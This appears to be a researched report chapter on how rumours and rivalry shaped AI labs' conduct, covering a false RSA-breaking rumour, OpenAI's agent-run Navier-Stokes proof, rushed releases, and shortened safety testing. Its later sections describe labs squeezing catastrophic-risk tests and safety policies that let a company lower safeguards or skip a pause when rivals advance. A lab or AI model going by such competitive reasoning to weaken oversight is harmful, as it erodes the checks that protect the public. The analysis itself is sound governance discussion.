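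People also noticed that an organiser of a cryptography workshop held at MIT earlier in the month had renamed one session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Musk then replied to Bruckhoff's post, "I've heard this from a few people", Khaama Press reported. He didn't name a laboratory or say who the people were.

The review group and the workshop title were good evidence that Anthropic had results which serious cryptographers were studying, because neither would make much sense otherwise. They gave no reason to think the results were about RSA. Musk's reply was weak evidence of anything, since by then almost everyone in the industry had heard the rumour from a few people, many of whom had probably heard it from one another.

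Germany's cybersecurity agency said its cryptographers were reviewing the matter intensively. An agency in that position has to look into a widespread claim whether or not it believes it, so the review was not evidence that the rumour was true, although some people took it as further confirmation.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and a member of the review group, called some of the claims exaggerated and others "flat out wrong". He was better placed than most to judge, because the group had held drafts of Anthropic's papers since 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026). He also told researchers to have a second and third plan ready before the first one failed, which is sensible advice that a nervous reader might mistake for a hint.

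The laboratories kept quiet all weekend. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result "a clown show". Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, since it was about to publish and wanted reviewers to finish first. But a single sentence saying that its results did not concern RSA would have ended most of the alarm without revealing anything dangerous. Once a company starts answering rumours, though, people will read more into its silence the next time.

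### What Anthropic published

On the morning of Monday 30 November the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had obtained an advance copy. He wrote that the result was real, very significant and unrelated to RSA. He also posted a hash of the paper's title, a short string of characters calculated from it. Finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible, so anyone could later check that he had known the title. Within an hour another researcher, Michael Debono, had worked out a matching title, which referred to lattices.

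The hash was the best signal in the affair. Kobeissi could not have produced it without knowing the title, and strangers could test it without trusting him. It proved only that he knew the title, so his opinion of the paper's importance still rested on his own judgement. But the title did show which family of cryptography the paper was about.

Anthropic published four papers that evening, which an unreleased research version of Claude had helped to produce. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one described new ways a quantum computer might attack lattice-based standards, while the other three supported the security of such systems. Anthropic said the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". It also said they lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the standards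 use.

The review group agreed that the standards were safe for now. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, quantified the margin in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. He said that even a quantum computer that performed 2<sup>1000</sup> operations would fall well short of what the method needs against the weakest approved setting. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. Lyubashevsky helped design the standards and so has a stake in them, but Anthropic, which had more to gain from claiming a practical break, reached the same conclusion about its own discovery.

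Leverrier's question of 20 November had come closest to the truth. He had asked about lattices while others were talking about Bitcoin, and the conversation then moved to RSA, probably because far more people depend on it and have heard of it. Anyone who judged the rumours by how many people repeated them would have picked the wrong system.

### Did the rumour move Bitcoin?

Bitcoin fell to $58,013 on the Monday afternoon, about 25 per cent below its price at the start of November. Some reports blamed the rumour, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because the first post that Thorn traced, on 15 November, offered it as a theory of why prices were already falling. COINTURK noted that no firm data showed people were selling because of the rumour.

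When a price falls, people look for a cause, and a secret breakthrough is a more satisfying explanation than investors generally becoming less willing to take risks. Once the rumour spread, it may well have persuaded some Bitcoin holders to sell, which could still have made the fall worse. Testing this would require comparing Bitcoin's price with those of similar investments in the hours after particular posts, such as Musk's.

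The connection was also technically weak, because Bitcoin uses neither RSA nor lattices. The original rumour, about elliptic curves, mattered most to Bitcoin, but it had largely dropped out of the discussion by the time the price reached that low. Still, traders don't always distinguish between kinds of cryptography, and a frightened trader might reasonably think that a laboratory able to break one kind could soon break another.

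### The NSA's advisory

The rumours became harder to dismiss altogether on 2 December, two days after Anthropic's papers, when America's National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the agency cited new discoveries by AI companies, alongside progress in quantum computing, as a significant threat.

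The NSA also signed a calmer joint statement that day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office. The three agencies wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026). They added that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither document named a company, an algorithm or a discovery.

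Both documents can be right. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them until someone can read them, so a military secret that must last 30 years may need better protection now, even if no one can break the encryption this year. The adviser to an ordinary company has less reason to worry.

Many readers assumed the NSA issued its advisory in response to Anthropic's papers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* cited them as an example of the advances behind the advisory. Freedom Bunker thought the papers and the advisory were unrelated, and the Financial Times's source for an early December report also rejected the connection.

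The content of the advice supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's main result slightly lowers confidence in lattice-based systems, which the NSA wants people to adopt. It would be odd to respond to a possible weakness in those systems by telling everyone to adopt them faster. A discovery that affected older cryptography would explain the advice much better. This isn't conclusive, because the review group also recommended continuing the move after it had studied Anthropic's papers, and some systems in use already rely on lattices.

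The government had already been pushing in this direction for months. The president had signed an order on the subject in June, and rules issued in October required new national security systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. Nicholas DiCola, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, thought the rumour about RSA had prompted the advisory. If he was right, the advisory would be poor evidence for the rumour. But the agencies wrote that companies had disclosed discoveries to them, so they were not responding only to the rumour.

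### What the rumours got right and wrong

People who said that AI laboratories were holding unpublished results in cryptography were right, and Aaronson's confidence on this point was justified. Anthropic had at least one such result, which reviewers were reading while the first rumours spread. The agencies' statement suggests that there may have been others.

People who said that a laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA had no good evidence for it, and none had appeared by 4 December. Nobody had published a method, demonstrated one on a key of that size or claimed to have seen it done. A laboratory could still have such a method, since a responsible one would tell the government before the public. The joint statement is vague enough to allow for this, but it would fit many lesser discoveries just as well, and a fast way to break RSA would be hard to describe as posing no immediate and widespread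 threat.

The affair is therefore clearer evidence that watching distorts judgement than that it creates too much urgency. Thousands of people spent a weekend worrying about the wrong system, although a better guess had been public for more than a week. It is less clear whether they worried too much. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason in Anthropic's papers to change its timetable, under which organisations should protect their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. But the NSA, which knew of discoveries that the public did not, told its own users to hurry.

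## What AI companies did when a rival seemed ahead

AI companies rarely say what made them start a project. OpenAI did in September 2026, when it announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem and said a rumour was one of its reasons for working on it. In most other cases, the evidence comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees. The company in those cases was usually reacting to a product that anyone could try.

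### The rumour and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

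OpenAI gives its own account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Since 28 August it had been training a new internal model that was doing far better at mathematics than earlier ones. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They then set the new model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important questions.

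OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that the fluid always stays smooth, and proving either of the other two would show that it can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave the first pair to some groups and the second pair to others.

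The agents also tried easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction (viscosity). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that such a fluid can break down without any outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest.

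The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge finish checking a proof about the Euler equations in Lean |
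| 28 August | OpenAI is training its new model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and begins its effort |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, with a statement criticising OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

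Counting back 88 hours from any time on 5 September puts the start between the morning of 1 September and the morning of 2 September, so OpenAI launched its first agents within about a day of hearing the rumour.

### What the rumour got wrong

The rumour apparently referred to work by Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force, and had proved similar results for two other fluid models. None of these results solved a Millennium problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that they also believed they had a proof for a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem, but had not yet verified it.

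The newsletter Understanding AI described rumours that Anthropic had solved two Millennium problems. Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, was working with Buckmaster in his spare time and without the company's official support, and the two men had used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. As the story spread, people had probably begun to describe a result related to Navier–Stokes as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem itself, and to credit Anthropic with its employee's work.

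Buckmaster tried to correct this on 3 September, when he told a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumours were probably about him. OpenAI says it "later realized" whom they concerned, but doesn't say when. Its biggest push may have come after Buckmaster's message. If the Euler work began when the first agents started, its 50 hours ended on 3 or 4 September, and OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after that. We don't know whether the message had reached the people who made that decision.

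### Buckmaster's allegations and OpenAI's denials

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their approach. He had reason to suspect this because OpenAI began only after hearing about their work, and its proof used an outside force, a route he said almost nobody else was trying. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

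But OpenAI could have found that method without a leak. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed it over several years. It adds together an infinite series of well-behaved flows whose total is not well behaved. By 2023 they had shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a rougher kind of force, and the remaining step was to do this with a smooth one. The agents could have found this work in the copy of the internet they were able to read, and the official problem mentions forces, which could have given them a reason to try the method.

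Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, said the company had solved its Euler problem by totally different means. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he told reporters. His denial does not rule out that gossip affected the choice of problem. By 6 September, OpenAI believed from the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. If it believed this before it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes, the rumour may have helped it choose the target as well as the starting date. OpenAI says it chose Navier–Stokes because its agents had succeeded with Euler.

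Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into Codex. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked about training. He added that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI later said that nobody had accessed the pair's data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that data from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped improve its models, but it called this unlikely.

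That question is the hardest to settle from outside. OpenAI says it offered to show the two men all its prompts. Those could reveal whether someone had passed on their ideas directly, but not what a model absorbed in training. Somebody independent would have to search the training data for the pair's drafts, and even finding them would not prove that they made a difference.

The last part of the dispute concerns the talks on 6 September. Buckmaster said he was offered the chance to write up the Navier–Stokes result himself, with credit to OpenAI's model but without Alpöge as a co-author. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reported his claim that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed for working at Anthropic. Buckmaster also said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI says it offered to publish together and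 recognise the pair's priority. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and there is no public recording of the talks.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, the company broke a convention among mathematicians. Understanding AI argued that rushing to finish a problem after hearing of someone else's early progress might be normal between rival companies but is bad form in mathematics. If everyone did it, mathematicians would have to hide unfinished work. The pair could have posted a hash of their results to prove when they had them, as Nadim Kobeissi did with a paper's title in November. That would have protected their claim to the Euler result, but it would not have stopped a richer competitor from going on to the bigger prize.

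### Was it the rumour or the new model?

OpenAI names both causes, and each explains a different part of what happened. The attempt succeeded because of the model. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal frontier model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* added that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A company with such a model would surely have tried it on famous problems before long.

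The rumour better explains why OpenAI tried that week. Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "were curious if ours could do it too". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said they hadn't expected their model to solve any of the Millennium problems. People seldom spend heavily on something they expect to fail, so the rumour probably made the attempt seem more worthwhile. It was reasonable to treat it as evidence, because if one company's AI could solve such a problem, a similar model at another company might too.

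Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, which is a lot for a mathematical proof but little for OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, about 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), would have cost $15 million at the public price for Astra. The 130 billion tokens produced for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million at that price. More than half the tokens went to other problems, so OpenAI was already searching widely and expensively, not just following up its success with Euler.

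This is the clearest known case of a false rumour leading an AI company to act. Nobody had announced a solution to two Millennium problems, and the work behind the rumour hadn't solved even one. But OpenAI's reaction hardly seems a mistake, since it spent an affordable sum testing a new model and got a historic result. Those who had ignored such talk had underestimated what AI could do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

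Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable, but published early because OpenAI had heard about their work. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". Hill and Stein found that structural biologists also produce worse work on projects that attract rivals.

### Where the proof stands

The Lean check makes a faulty step in OpenAI's proof very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in the code means the same as the official problem statement. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, a later report based on the BBC's, said that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

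Under the Clay Institute's rules for the prize, a solution has to appear in an approved publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

Some mathematicians also cared more about whether a fluid can break down with no outside force acting on it. OpenAI's result satisfies the official wording of the problem, which allows a smooth force, but leaves that question open. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a 79-page paper claiming to answer it. The proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted.

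Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reported that the two men had hurried again, publishing before they finished editing because they feared others would publish first. Scientists often overestimate that risk, but a company had beaten these two to a related result ten weeks earlier.

### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November, American time, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP and VNP are different. VP is roughly the class of algebraic calculations that a computer can do with a manageable number of additions and multiplications, while VNP also includes some that seem much harder. Both proofs use the permanent, a sum calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent looks almost the same as another sum, the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly.

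Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its proof that VP ≠ VNP first and OpenAI published its own a few hours later. 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) put the gap at about four hours and said the proofs shared some ideas but differed at several key steps. Both companies supplied Lean versions of their proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that Anthropic's also passed three separately written checking programs, though Root.cz knew of no full check by human mathematicians.

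Similar results can appear close together without any rivalry between companies, so the timing alone doesn't show that one company copied the other or hurried because of it. On 23 July two academic teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography, three hours and 18 minutes apart. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* explained that the teams had worked separately after hearing the same talk, and had used the same AI model. Merton's point that discoveries usually have several discoverers applies even more strongly when everyone can ask similar AI models the same question.

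OpenAI is unlikely to have written its VP proof in response to Anthropic's, since just translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean had taken 17 hours. But it may well have timed its release in response. If OpenAI already had a finished proof, it had good reason to publish as soon as Anthropic did, before Anthropic got all the credit. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes an earlier pair of announcements in October, when both companies reported faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. Repeated pairs like these suggest that the companies are close in mathematical ability, and perhaps that they time their releases, but are weak evidence that either is spying on the other.

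### Code reds

Companies have reacted more strongly to rivals' products than to rumours. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to work on AI products. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. Google therefore learned more from ChatGPT about what customers would tolerate than about what was technically possible.

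Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that Google staff who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of a team reviewing AI risks had overruled colleagues who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the list to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

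Google's alarm was partly justified, because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history. The immediate danger to search, Google's main business, was smaller than it seemed, since search revenue still grew by about 8 per cent in 2023. Google might have done worse if it had stayed calm, but this can't be tested.

Three years later, OpenAI was responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to excellent reviews. On 1 December, Altman declared his own code red in a memo that The Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days later.

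Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the model had been in development for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for its release that week. Altman, who had declared the code red, told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. He had an interest in sounding confident, but his statement is unusually direct evidence that OpenAI reacted more urgently than it needed to. Declaring the code red may still have been less risky than doing nothing, because a company can restart a delayed advertising project, but customers who leave may never come back.

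### DeepSeek and the race to release

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests and that anyone could download. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The Information reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

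Much of the alarm came from the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure for V3, the model on which it built R1, a month before investors panicked. It had also said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in AI costs and that it matched American models seven to ten months older. He was a competitor, and he used the essay to call for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but DeepSeek's own caveat supported his point about cost.

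Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On 31 January, OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and many people took it as a reply to R1. But Altman had posted on 17 January, before R1 came out, that he planned to release o3-mini in about two weeks. Without that post, it would have looked clear that OpenAI had rushed the release because of R1.

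Rival companies' releases often fall suspiciously close together. OpenAI presented its video generator Sora the same day in February 2024 that Google announced Gemini 1.5, and launched GPT-4o that May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other.

Some of these matches would happen by chance. Suppose four companies each make ten notable announcements a year, on working days chosen at random. Each of the six pairs of companies would share a date about 0.4 times a year, so there would be two or three coincidences a year without any planning. Two releases within minutes of each other are harder to explain by chance, though companies often launch products at the same time of day. A date just before a rival's conference is more suspicious, because the rival announces the conference months ahead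 and a company can plan around it without hearing any rumour.

Moving an announcement by a day is harmless if the product is ready, but dangerous if the company sets the date first and then fits the safety tests into whatever time is left.

### Shorter tests

Several OpenAI employees told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its May launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

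The Financial Times reported a broader change in April 2025. Staff and outside testers said OpenAI now gave them days to examine new models, when it had once given them months. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, and said some dangerous abilities were found only after two. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the change. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests.

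OpenAI's answer is partly convincing. A test that once took a person a week can now take a program an hour, and a model that differs little from the last one may need less checking. But automation helps much less with tests in which people must spend time discovering what a model can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also said that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and so might have missed some abilities.

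These reports are good evidence that testing periods shrank and fairly good evidence that competition was one reason. They don't show that rumours about rivals contributed much. OpenAI's competitors were publicly releasing strong models, so its managers could have felt the same pressure without reading any leaks. No one has shown that the shorter testing led to a particular accident.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

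By April 2025, companies had begun to account for competitors in their safety rules. That month, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

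Anthropic had included a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. If another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the earlier pledge with published safety plans and regular reports on risk.

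The case for these clauses is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. If its competitors carry on, they will build the dangerous systems anyway, perhaps with less care, and the company that stopped will lose its influence over how others behave. Anyone who thinks companies differ greatly in how careful they are will find this persuasive. The case against is that every company can make the same argument. If several are nearly level, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong's race model can take only as much care as its lead allows.

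The clauses also make judgements about rivals part of a safety decision, and OpenAI's relies on much better evidence than Anthropic's. OpenAI's exception applies when a competitor releases a system, which outsiders can then test. Anthropic has to judge whether it is ahead, and that depends partly on models its rivals haven't released. Companies can hold models back long enough that a company that seems three months ahead on released products could really be behind, and would then have an honest reason not to pause. A company that overestimates its rivals will pause too seldom, and a false rumour can lead it to overestimate them.

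Close and reliable monitoring of rivals could also make Anthropic's policy stricter in practice by removing the excuse for not pausing. If the company knew for certain that it was six months ahead, its own reasoning would favour a pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

### Attempts to change the pattern

Mathematicians quickly objected to how AI companies were competing in their field. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI then consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI's October release followed some of the group's recommendations and included rules for correcting and citing the papers.

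Those rules cover credit and accuracy after a company has found a result. They don't limit what it may do when it hears that someone else is close to one. Within two months, Alpöge and Buckmaster had rushed out another unedited paper, and the two companies had published their VP proofs on the same day.

OpenAI ended its Navier–Stokes announcement by saying that its goals might require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too.

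Evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models and notice rushed tests early enough to object. If they could also report what they saw, rivals would have less need for gossip. A trusted statement on 1 September that Anthropic had not solved two Millennium problems would have removed one of OpenAI's two reasons for starting when it did. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, detecting hidden capabilities faster also makes it easier for companies to hold back.

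One objection is that evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Another is that a company that volunteers for inspection can also withdraw. A harder problem is deciding how much to publish. Rivals have no reason to relax if an evaluator publishes too little, but too much detail may show them that they are behind or which method to copy. Evaluators might therefore be most useful if they reported whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but not how good its models are.

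Two companies also can't decide how fast the rest of the industry moves. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested within days that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. As long as one serious competitor stays outside the arrangement, the others will go on looking for signs of what it can do, and their safety policies may still give them a reason to keep up.
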